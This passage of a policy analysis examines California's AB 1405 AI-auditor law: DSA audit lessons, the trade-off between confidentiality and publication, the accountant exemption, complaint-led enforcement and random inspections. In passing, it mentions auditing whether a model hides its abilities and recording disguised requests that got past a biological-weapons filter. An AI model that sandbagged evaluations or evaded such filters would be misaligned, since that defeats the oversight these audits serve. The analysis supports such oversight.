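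Those refusals are one of the critics' main complaints. Ernst & Young (EY) skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook because the European Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA and points out that these were the provisions where an audit mattered most.

He also found that EY mostly copied the text of the law as its test of compliance. Where Facebook had its own definitions, EY added those. EY's contract ruled out giving opinions on legal interpretation. An auditor who lets the company define "promptly" can confirm only that the company meets its own definition. The same could easily happen under AB 1405, since a developer's SB 53 framework consists of promises the developer wrote.

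The European reports also show how a statement of limits can go wrong. In its audit of YouTube, under the heading "Inherent limitations", EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" because algorithms may not always work as intended, but that is a good reason to examine them. AB 1405 is better because it requires auditors to state the particular gaps in each audit, though an auditor could still paste the same disclaimer into every report. GovOps could require auditors to explain how each gap affected each result.

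*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined audits of 19 services and also found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight audits assessed a single duty on how influencers disclose paid content. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

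X, formerly Twitter, had the most critical auditor of the first round. FTI Consulting found that X had failed to assess some risks from its recommendation system and advertising, among other things. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these points and then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, takes this as a sign that platforms can escape a critical auditor. X may have had other reasons for the change, but BDO belonged to an industry group that had already advised auditors to withhold such opinions, so its position was easy to predict.

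In the third round, published in late 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify all users' ages, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument. But Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that these documents measure companies against the DSA and do not establish whether users are safe.

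On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which subjects its search function to independent audits, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI, a Californian developer, will therefore have to publish audits of that function in Europe, but it may keep any covered AI audit in California private.

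### The case for confidentiality

People speak more freely to an auditor when their words will stay private. An engineer might admit that her team skipped a test to meet a launch date, but probably not if the admission would appear online under her employer's name. Publishing the findings without the interviews would reduce this problem, though colleagues on a small team might still guess who had talked.

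The stronger version of this argument is that a duty to publish could discourage developers from having audits at all. Because AB 1405 leaves audits voluntary, a developer that suspected a serious fault could avoid embarrassment by not hiring an auditor, and might then never find the fault. This is a good reason not to require publication of voluntary audits, but it does not apply to the child safety audits under SB 1119, which operators cannot refuse.

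Audit reports can also contain trade secrets and information that would help attackers. If an auditor records which disguised requests got past a biological-weapons filter, publishing the list would be reckless. AB 1405 makes reports more likely to contain such details because it requires them to include the documentation behind their results. These risks justify redacting parts of a report, but not keeping all of it secret. Marlow could disclose that it skipped the August test without revealing anything that would help someone build a weapon.

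Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, as the Assembly committee quoted it, would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Evaluators would otherwise be mostly free to publish their concerns, including concerns about how the developer treated them during the review. They would also publish whether they thought the developer's redactions were appropriate, which would make it harder for the developer to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

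### The case for publication

The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in 2025 that audits provide some transparency "when shared publicly", and that people are more likely to trust AI systems when they know someone has independently verified them. This argument depends on public sharing, which AB 1405 does not require. People would also be wrong to trust an AI system on the basis of favourable extracts from its audit report.

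The committee also expected mandatory audits to make it easier to compare AI systems. Publishing the reports would help, but comparisons could mislead if each developer is audited against its own promises. A developer that kept all three of its vague promises would look better than one that kept 19 of 20 strict ones. Readers would need to see the promises beside the results, and the audits would need similar scopes.

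Deterrence does not necessarily require publication. In the Gujarat experiment, factories cut their pollution when a regulator that could punish them received honest reports. California could have required auditors to file reports confidentially with the Attorney General, as an early draft of SB 53 would have done. Drafts of SB 243, SB 503 and AB 1018 would instead have required companies to publish high-level summaries. Under the draft Great American AI Act, a federal center would receive the full results confidentially and publish combined findings. Illinois gives state officials access to the reports and requires developers to publish at least a summary of the findings.

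Europe's experience suggests that publishing audit reports is most useful for checking the auditors. Publication allowed outsiders to discover that EY had skipped 14 provisions and that eight auditors had applied one duty inconsistently in their reports, though it did not make the first audits rigorous or stop X from changing firms. Under AB 1405's rules, a developer could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one without anyone outside knowing. The lack of publication is a serious weakness because the law relies on clients to judge auditors' quality, and clients have no published audits to judge them by.

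For audits that the law requires, publishing redacted findings therefore seems more justified than keeping them secret. For voluntary audits, a narrower rule would prevent the worst abuse without discouraging developers from hiring auditors. A developer could keep the whole report private, but if it cited the audit in public, it would have to release the results, the finding on adherence and the limitations together. GovOps can't impose this rule on developers directly. It could arguably adopt a standard of professional conduct that bars registered auditors from accepting a contract without a clause requiring this disclosure. That clause would give Marlow's auditor the right to object when the extract omitted the August release.

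## The exemption for licensed accountants

AB 1405 sets rules on independence, competence and the contents of the audit report, but licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead. Lawyers call this deemed compliance, because the law treats someone who meets one set of rules as having met another. The August 2026 rewrite added the exemption.

### Who qualifies

The enacted text of AB 1405 on CalMatters exempts accountants with a current California licence, firms with a California permit, and accountants from other states who may practise in California without a California licence under a "practice privilege". This privilege is becoming easier to obtain. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *AB 1175* (2025) describes a bill, since enacted, that lets an accountant with an active licence from another state practise in California without showing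 that the two states' requirements are equivalent.

A firm's exemption also covers its owners and employees when they act "within the scope of that license or permit". It covers an engineer who has never studied accounting while she works on an accounting firm's audit, but not if she does the same work for a sister company that has no permit.

A specialist AI laboratory can't obtain the exemption by hiring an accountant, because the laboratory itself is the registered auditor and has no permit. It can't easily get a permit either, because California requires licensed accountants to own most of an accounting firm. This rules out a laboratory owned by its founding biologists and engineers.

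Accountants must still register, because the exemption refers to them as registered AI auditors and does not lift the ban on unregistered audits. Like other auditors, they must pay the fee, file their audit procedure, follow recognised industry standards and display their registration number. They must also keep their evidence for ten years, although California's accountancy law generally requires only seven for audit files.

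The official summary printed with the bill says accountants are exempt from certain requirements "related to reporting information to the agency", but the exemption concerns the report an auditor gives to the auditee. A firm that relied on this wording and filed nothing with GovOps could not lawfully sell a covered AI audit from 2029.

### The conditions

To use the exemption, an accountant must comply with "all applicable professional standards". The law lists the California Accountancy Act and its regulations, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the AICPA's attestation standards. The code covers matters such as independence and honesty, and the attestation standards cover how an accountant plans the work, gathers evidence and reports a conclusion.

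The word "all" could make the exemption easy to lose. California's accountancy regulations require at least 20 hours of continuing education a year, and breach of that rule was among the three most common reasons for the 2,004 citations in the California Board of Accountancy's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024–25* (2025). On a strict reading, an accountant who completed only 18 hours would lose the exemption even if the audit was otherwise faultless. A court would more likely read "applicable" as covering only standards that bear on the audit. Even on the strict reading, the accountant would have to meet AB 1405's ordinary rules but would not automatically have broken them.

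The report must also address "the subject matter required by this chapter". This could mean all six items that AB 1405 requires, so that the exemption mostly frees accountants from having to use the law's wording. It could also mean only the controls under audit. An accountant could then leave out the remedies for each deficiency, because the attestation standards don't require them.

The difference matters most for agreed-upon procedures, in which the client chooses what the accountant checks and the accountant reports the findings without an overall conclusion. Marlow AI, the hypothetical developer that skipped one test in 2029, could ask an accountant to confirm that test records exist for February, May and November. The report would be accurate but would omit the skipped August test. The AICPA's standards permit this kind of work, so only AB 1405's condition on subject matter could prevent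 it. GovOps should probably adopt the stricter reading, since otherwise an accountant could issue a report without saying whether the developer followed its protocols.

### The two sets of rules compared

| Subject | AB 1405 | AICPA code and standards | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | No direct interest of any size, and no material indirect one, for the firm, the audit team and certain others | AICPA |
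| Self-review | No audit of anything the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated | Some advice and drafting allowed if the client oversees the work and takes responsibility for it | AB 1405 |
| Job offers during an audit | No seeking, negotiating or accepting a job | Anyone who discusses a job or receives an offer must tell the firm and leave the team | AICPA, slightly |
| Former employees | A 12-month wait for people with a material role in the subject | No part in an audit of any period when they worked for the client | Depends on the dates |
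| Competence | The team must collectively have the necessary skills | The lead accountant must be satisfied that the team and outside specialists are collectively competent | Neither |

The AICPA code has a fixed rule on owning shares, whereas AB 1405 requires a judgement. Under the code, a junior analyst who owns $3,000 of the developer's stock may not work on the audit, no matter how small that holding is compared with the firm's fee. The code also has detailed rules on spouses and dependants. For ties it does not list, accountants must assess how seriously the tie threatens their independence and whether any safeguard would be enough.

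The exemption helps accountants most with self-review. Suppose Marlow needs a procedure to block untested releases. A specialist firm that writes the procedure is barred from ever auditing it. An accounting firm could in some cases draft it and audit it the next year, if a suitably knowledgeable Marlow manager oversaw the drafting and took responsibility for the result. The accountants would have to consider whether they could still judge the procedure objectively, and they could not run it or make Marlow's decisions. However, it is hard to establish afterwards whether the manager really took charge or merely signed what the accountants had written.

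Either AB 1405 or the AICPA code can be stricter about former employees, depending on the case. The code, like the federal rules for listed companies, would keep an engineer off an audit that covers her last year at Marlow, even if she left long enough ago for AB 1405 to let her join. But if she left in December 2028, AB 1405 would keep her off a March 2029 audit that covered only January and February of that year, though the code would not.

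Neither set of rules stops an auditor from joining the developer after the audit. But if a former auditor takes a key position at the client, the code requires the firm to consider whether that person knows its audit plan well enough to get around it, and to change the plan if necessary.

Accountants must also still follow two rules that the rewrite deleted for everyone else. They may not knowingly misrepresent facts, and they owe their clients an express duty of confidentiality, with exceptions such as official inquiries.

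The attestation standards also bar an accountant from accepting an engagement without suitable criteria, which must be relevant, objective, complete and measurable. A developer's promise to review flagged conversations within 24 hours probably meets that test, but a promise to take "appropriate" precautions does not unless the developer defines the word. An accountant might therefore have to refuse to audit the second promise, while a specialist under AB 1405 could accept the job and explain its own judgement.

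### Whether accountants must field people who know AI

AB 1405's competence duty is in the same list as its independence rules, and the exemption covers the whole list. Read literally, the bill therefore does not require an accounting firm to assign people with the necessary specialised expertise.

The professional rules fill most of this gap. The exemption mentions "professional competence" and "due care", and the AICPA code limits accountants to work they can reasonably expect to complete competently. The attestation standards require knowledge of the subject matter, which can come partly from an outside specialist. If three accountants with no biological training audited the quality of a biological-weapons test, they would breach those standards. They would then lose the exemption and also breach AB 1405's own competence duty.

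An accountant's licence is weak evidence of this knowledge. The national examination mainly tests accounting, auditing and tax, although candidates can choose a section on information systems and controls. That section's material is useful for tracing an approval through a company's records, but it is little help in determining whether a model is hiding its abilities.

The exemption leaves a larger gap in GovOps's power to add professional standards, because it also covers the duty to follow those additions. If GovOps required auditors of frontier models to complete special training, or limited how much income they could earn from one client, accountants could argue that the law already treats them as complying. GovOps could respond that its additions count as "applicable professional standards", which accountants must follow to qualify for the exemption. That argument is clever but somewhat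 circular, since the additions apply only through the list of duties from which accountants are exempt. If it failed, many of the improvements GovOps could make would bind specialist laboratories but not the largest auditors.

### Discipline through the Board of Accountancy

The ordinary procedure ends with GovOps removing an auditor from the registry. AB 1405 adds a separate procedure for accountants and firms in good standing. If GovOps determines that one of them has violated the law, it must notify the accountant or firm and the California Board of Accountancy in writing. The Board investigates under its existing powers and reports its findings and any action it takes to GovOps.

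GovOps has to determine that a violation occurred before the Board investigates whether one did, which is an odd order. GovOps's power to investigate also applies "except as provided" by the procedure for accountants, so it is unclear how much evidence it may gather first. The most workable reading is that GovOps examines the complaint, reaches a preliminary view and passes the case to the Board.

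The Board's existing powers may not cover every violation. A dishonest audit report would plainly breach accountancy law, but leaving a registration number off an advertisement breaches only AB 1405, and the Board might conclude that it can't punish that. GovOps could still try to remove the accountant from the registry, because the clause that allows removal for a violation has no exception for accountants.

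The Board already has experience of discipline, whereas GovOps is starting from nothing. The Board oversees nearly 115,000 individuals and firms and, in the year to June 2025, closed 5,935 investigations in an average of 87 days. It took only 28 disciplinary actions that year, and cases sent to the Attorney General for formal discipline took an average of 621 days from start to finish, against a target of 540. The Board attributed the delay partly to matters outside its control, such as the scheduling of hearings. If a complaint filed on 2 January 2029 took 621 days, it would be resolved in mid-September 2030, by which time the developer might have released several more models.

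Eight of the 15 seats on the California Board of Accountancy belong to members of the public whom it does not license, so accountants are not judged only by other accountants. But AB 1405 does not require the Board to have anyone who understands AI.

### What the Board and CalCPA wanted

The Board's recorded opposition dates from the 2025 bill, which had no exemption. The Board predicted inconsistent audits and overlapping regulation. In comments that the Senate Appropriations Committee quoted, it also warned that the cost of reports would vary and that coordinating two regulators could add to it.

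In 2026, the Board's Legislative Committee discussed AB 1405 and four other AI bills, and considered concerns about the criteria, oversight and professional standards for auditors who are not accountants, according to Starbridge's *California Board of Accountancy Legislative Committee Legislative Committee Meeting*. AI auditing also appears to have been on the agenda when the full Board met in Sacramento on 16 and 17 July, judging by the headline of Elnaka (2026), *California Board of Accountancy’s July 2026 Meeting Advances CPA Licensure*.

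At that time the Board stood to gain influence through SB 813. The June version of that bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have given the Board's president or a delegate one of seven seats on a planned standards commission. Legislators dropped the commission in August, but the next day they rewrote AB 1405 to give the Board its role in discipline.

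It is unclear whether the rewrite changed the Board's position. CalMatters' *California Board of Accountancy* lists the Board's last recorded position as "Against", but under the bill's old title, which referred to enrollment. The Board is not on the Senate's August list of opponents, but that is weak evidence of a change because the Senate verified the list on the day of the rewrite, and the Board does not seem to have announced that it had withdrawn its opposition. The exemption partly addresses the Board's complaint about overlapping regulation. It does not address the complaint that unqualified people could perform audits, since anyone who is not a licensed accountant can still register without an examination.

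The California Society of CPAs (CalCPA), which has nearly 40,000 members, is not on the bill's published lists of supporters and opponents. It set out its general position in *California Counts on California CPAs* (2026), a packet for legislators. There it calls the profession's rules a "plug-and-play framework" for AI, says the state does not need a new model of trust, and urges lawmakers not to move too fast before standards mature. CalCPA's *Annual Impact Report* mentions new policy positions on AI assurance alongside the society's work to protect accountants' field of practice from outsiders. AB 1405 gave CalCPA the framework it wanted for its own members but left the market open to the competitors it had warned about.

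### The case for the exemption

The exemption seems reasonable because accountants already belong to a licensed profession with enforceable rules. CalMatters' *AB 1175* (2025) notes that practising public accountancy without a permit or practice privilege is a crime. The Board also monitors a compulsory peer review programme, in which other accountants examine a firm's work. AB 1405 creates no similar programme for other auditors, and GovOps can investigate a registered auditor only after receiving a report of misconduct.

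Supporters can also argue that double regulation wastes money. Without the exemption, a firm would have to check every relationship against two definitions of independence and write reports that meet two sets of requirements. The argument is fair for reports, where the requirements differ mostly in form, but weaker for independence, because accountants who audit listed companies already apply federal rules on top of their profession's own.

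The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy came close to asking for an exemption in 2025, when it wrote that AB 1405 should not override "more robust standards" for auditors in other fields. The legislature could have protected those standards without an exemption by requiring accountants to follow whichever rule is stricter. Under the exemption, the AICPA code applies even on self-review, where it is looser than AB 1405.

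### Competition with specialist evaluators

The main objection is that two auditors doing the same job for the same developer will follow different rules. Accounting firms, which have the most consulting to sell, get the more flexible rule on auditing their own advice. Suppose a developer, Marlow, has $500,000 to spend on new safety procedures and $200,000 for an audit of them. A specialist firm has to choose one contract. An accounting firm may be able to arrange its work to take both, and it can offer Marlow the convenience of a single supplier.

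Accountants can reply that they have more obligations overall. The AICPA code binds them with or without the exemption, so removing it would leave specialists with one set of rules and accountants with two. Unlike specialists, accountants must also turn down work that lacks suitable criteria. This is a good answer to the charge that the exemption is a general favour to large firms, but it doesn't address the complaints about self-review or about future GovOps standards that might bind only the accountants' competitors.

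Accounting firms and laboratories may also work together more than they compete. An accounting firm can lead an audit and hire a laboratory to judge the biological tests, which gives the client both record-keeping skill and scientific knowledge. But the laboratory would then depend on the accounting firm for work, and a large firm with several laboratories to choose from might not pick the strictest one.

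A narrower exemption would answer most of these objections. The legislature could exempt licensed accountants from the report format requirements and most of the independence rules, but apply the self-review ban and GovOps's additions to everyone. It could also offer deemed compliance to other professions with suitable codes, such as certifiers who follow ISO/IEC 42006.

California's climate regulator has already proposed a similar approach for checks on companies' greenhouse gas figures. It would accept assurance standards from the AICPA, the international auditing standards board, ISO and AccountAbility, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA comments on assurance standards for California climate law*. The AICPA and CalCPA supported including the international board's standards, and CalCPA's packet describes the climate programme as a model for AI. GovOps could not take the same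 approach by regulation, because AB 1405 gives deemed compliance only to accountants.

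## Misconduct reports, investigation and removal

AB 1405 expressly authorizes GovOps to investigate an auditor only after someone reports a violation. The agency has no duty to look for bad audits, so enforcement depends largely on whether people who know about a violation are willing to report it.

### How a complaint proceeds

Suppose Marlow AI, the hypothetical developer that skipped a biological-weapons test before its August 2029 release, hires an obliging auditor. The lead auditor lets Marlow choose which releases to examine, Marlow leaves out August, and the report concludes that Marlow followed its framework. An analyst on the audit team thinks this breaches the duty of impartial judgement. Under the enacted text on CalMatters, her complaint could go through six steps:

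1. The analyst files a misconduct report through the GovOps website. Any natural person may file one, without having suffered harm or living in California. A company cannot, but one of its managers can.
2. GovOps decides whether to investigate. It "may" do so but does not have to, and it has no deadline and no duty to tell the analyst what it decides.
3. If GovOps investigates, it may obtain information "reasonably necessary" to determine whether the auditor broke the law, such as the audit file.
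4. GovOps must share the complaint with other state agencies "as necessary for enforcement purposes".
5. If GovOps finds a violation, it has grounds to remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General or another suitable authority.
6. Before removing the auditor, GovOps must give it written notice of the reasons and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal.

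For accountants in good standing, the California Board of Accountancy takes over the investigation.

The duty to share complaints dates from April 2025, when the Assembly privacy committee noticed that the bill did not explain what would happen to complaints. The committee expected audited companies to use the complaint system to make sure auditors did their work correctly. However, a company such as Marlow has little reason to complain about a report that clears it.

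GovOps may struggle to get the evidence it needs. AB 1405 does not mention subpoenas, and it sets no penalty for an auditor that ignores a request for documents. A general provision of the Government Code lets the heads of state departments issue subpoenas, and it may cover GovOps. The agency could also adopt a standard of professional conduct requiring registered auditors to cooperate, which would make refusal itself a violation.

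The right to cure a violation suits small breaches, such as an advertisement that omits the auditor's registration number and can be reprinted. A misleading report that Marlow's board has already relied on is harder to undo. If GovOps accepted a promise to do better, auditors could break the rules until caught and lose nothing. But the law lets GovOps decide how auditors may cure a violation, so it could require Marlow's auditor to pay another registered firm to repeat the audit. The auditor could keep selling audits in the meantime, because AB 1405 does not provide for temporary suspension. The notice requirement applies only to removal, so GovOps could refer the case to the Attorney General immediately.

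GovOps must keep each misconduct report for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years. If Marlow's auditor leaves the registry in 2035, GovOps must keep the analyst's 2030 complaint until 2045. With these records, investigators could notice if employees on three different audits had made the same allegation. Clients may never see such a pattern, because the law does not require GovOps to publish complaints, findings or removals. GovOps could take a removed firm off its website without announcing the removal.

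### Protection for the auditor's employees

AB 1405 protects the analyst when she reports her own employer, even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information indicates the auditor violated AB 1405. She can report to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner (the state official who handles workplace claims), or through the GovOps website.

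Her employer may not stop her, including by putting a nondisclosure clause in her contract or trying to enforce one. It also may not retaliate by, for example, firing or demoting her. The 2025 bill prohibited retaliation for "disclosing information", and the enacted law also expressly prohibits retaliation for filing a misconduct report.

The protection covers employees but not a freelance biologist whom a small firm hires for a single audit. It also covers only reports of the auditor's violations, so it does not apply if the analyst wants to report something dangerous that she found at Marlow. Two other California laws cover some of those cases.

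| | AB 1405 | Labor Code section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | The auditor's employees | Employees in general | A frontier developer's employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | The auditor's violations of AB 1405 | Violations of state or federal statutes, or of local, state or federal rules | The developer's violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk |
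| Whom they may tell | The Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or GovOps | A government agency, or someone at work with authority over them or the power to investigate | The Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people at the developer |

If Marlow didn't follow its published framework, it violated SB 53, and the analyst can report that under section 1102.5. A California appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013) that this section also protects employees who report lawbreaking by someone other than their employer. Marlow might threaten to sue her for revealing trade secrets, but federal law gives immunity to anyone who discloses one in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

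The analyst has less protection if the danger she finds breaks no law. Suppose she learns that a Marlow model can help design a pathogen and that Marlow's framework contains no promise that covers the problem. A Marlow safety engineer could report this under SB 53. The analyst probably could not, because she doesn't work for a developer. Section 1102.5 probably wouldn't protect her either, because it generally requires a suspected violation of law. The legislature could fix this by extending SB 53's protection to people who audit frontier developers.

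### Sanctions the law leaves out

AB 1405 sets no fines. It does not provide for routine inspections of auditors or require anyone to repeat a sample of their audits. It also does not expressly allow members of the public to sue an auditor for violating it, and California courts rarely infer such a right unless the legislature clearly intended one.

Removal is therefore the only penalty that GovOps can impose itself. It could put a specialist laboratory out of business, but a consulting firm that earns 1 per cent of its revenue from covered audits would lose little. Having no milder penalty may also make GovOps reluctant to act. If an auditor let a conflicted employee help with one audit, a $20,000 fine might be about right, but GovOps can only warn the firm or end its covered audit business. In most such cases it will probably choose the warning. A firm that is removed may also be able to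 register again.

AB 1405 does not give the Attorney General any penalties to seek either, so if a case were referred there, the state's lawyers would have to seek penalties under another law.

### Selling audits without registering

AB 1405's complaint system, investigation power and referral clause all concern "registered" auditors, as do its rules of conduct. Removal from the registry also cannot be used against an auditor that never registered. Someone who discovers an unregistered firm selling covered audits would have no dedicated complaint form for reporting it. GovOps could still pass on a tip, but AB 1405 gives it no express power to investigate the firm.

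California's Unfair Competition Law fills much of this gap. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and courts generally treat a business practice that violates another law as unlawful, even if that other law has no penalties. Selling a covered audit without registration should therefore count as unlawful, as should a registered auditor's breach of the independence rules, so the Attorney General should be able to act on a referral.

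The Attorney General, district attorneys and some other public lawyers can seek a court order to stop the violations and up to $2,500 for each one. A firm that intentionally disobeys the order risks up to $6,000 for each further violation. Private parties can sue only if they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. They can obtain a court order or get their money back, but not damages.

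A registered competitor may be the most likely private plaintiff. In *Law Offices of Mathew Higbee v. Expungement Assistance Services* (2013), a California appeal court let a lawyer sue a business he accused of practising law without a licence. He had never dealt with the business, but he alleged that its unlawful competition had cost him money. A registered auditor that lost work to an unregistered rival could make the same argument. An unregistered firm might also struggle to collect its fees, because courts often refuse to enforce a contract for work that the law prohibits.

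For a small firm, these penalties could cost less than registering. Suppose a laboratory sells one audit a year for $200,000 and registration costs $100,000, as it might if only 50 auditors shared GovOps's costs. If a court counted offering, selling and conducting the audit as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $7,500. Having to refund the $200,000 would be a stronger deterrent, but someone would first have to find out about the audit, which is hard when the report is confidential and the client is satisfied.

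### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has tried complaint-led enforcement of an AI audit law. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

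*Null Compliance* (2024) studied the first few months. Its sample was 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices about the employers' tools from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

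These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report means a violation.

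The published results also looked suspiciously good. Of 386 ratios comparing how often tools selected different groups, only nine were below the four-fifths warning line. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that line. Several also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers knew of no complaint to the city about any employer.

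In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in June 2025 that her department had not received a significant number of complaints. But she added that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. The helpline misdirected 75 per cent of the calls, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer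 that had supposedly broken the law. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The Comptroller's staff then repeated the department's only substantial check, a review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department did not accept that breaches were widespread. Both reviews covered the same companies, so the difference came from how the reviewers examined them. The sample also left out every employer that had not published an audit.

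The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells help with bias audits, still expected more consistent enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers that a regulator could often detect violations only through structured reviews.

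WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes how Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became the department's commissioner and made algorithmic decisions an early focus. Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff, and it gained a research division. In November 2026, WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. A complaint-led regulator can evidently become more active, but New York's did so only after a new administration took over and its budget grew.

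### How California compares

California has some advantages over New York. GovOps will have a list of auditors, whereas New York had no list of the employers it was supposed to supervise. AB 1405 also protects the auditors' employees, who know far more about an audit than a rejected job applicant knows about hiring software.

California's system is weaker in other ways. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that New York's department could investigate without a complaint but rarely did. GovOps has no express power to investigate without one. New York also requires employers to publish their audit results, which allowed students and state auditors to find problems, but AB 1405 requires no publication. The researchers' difficulty with scope could also recur, because an outsider may not be able to tell whether a firm missing from California's registry is breaking the law or only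 doing audits that fall outside the definition.

GovOps may also receive more complaints about strict auditors than about lenient ones. Neither a developer with a lenient report nor the auditor who wrote it has a reason to complain. But a manager at a developer with a harsh report could accuse the auditor of incompetence to discredit the findings. Competitors might file complaints to win clients. GovOps should therefore not use the number of complaints to decide which auditors to investigate.

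### Inspecting auditors without waiting for complaints

Congress chose a different system for the auditors of listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did them. The board can fine firms and bar individuals from auditing listed companies.

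In 39 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46 per cent in 2023, the PCAOB found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary audits, because inspectors choose many audits for their risk, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But complaints would have revealed few of these failures, since the companies had usually received the opinions they wanted.

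There is also some evidence that inspection improves audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries whose governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat experiment, in which repeated measurements were part of a system that made auditors more honest.

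The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million, which would be far too much for a registry with perhaps 50 members, but a smaller inspection scheme could cost much less. Suppose 50 auditors each perform ten covered audits a year at $200,000 each, and inspectors re-examine 25 of the 500 audits, chosen at random, at $50,000 each. The inspections would cost $1.25 million a year, or $2,500 per covered audit, which is 1.25 per cent of the audit's price. Each auditor would have about a 40 per cent chance of being inspected in any year. GovOps would probably need this money on top of its 2025 cost estimate, because the Senate Appropriations Committee's report of that estimate does not mention inspections.

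Inspectors would also see developers' secrets, and a leak could be serious. They would need to understand frontier models, and auditors and developers want to hire the few people who do. Some developers might give up voluntary audits to keep inspectors away from their records. The state could reduce these problems by having inspectors read files at the auditor's office and skip the most sensitive technical details. Inspectors would not need details about building a pathogen, for example, to see that an auditor had let its client choose the sample.

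A small programme of random inspections seems worth its cost. Although a bad audit of a film-recommendation program may hurt nobody, an audit that misses a skipped safety test for biological-weapons risks could contribute to a disaster. In one respect, the case for inspections is stronger for AI audits than for financial ones, because false accounts often come to light when a company runs out of money, while a developer can skip safety tests for years without any visible result.

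GovOps probably needs new legislation to send inspectors into firms that no one has complained about. In the meantime, it could adopt a competence standard that requires each registered auditor to have another registered auditor review one of its audits every year. American accounting firms once relied on this kind of peer review for their audits of listed companies, but a firm may go easy on a rival that could later review its own work. Weeks after Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen announced that its competitor Deloitte had reviewed and approved its auditing practice. GovOps would do better to choose the reviewers itself and receive their reports.
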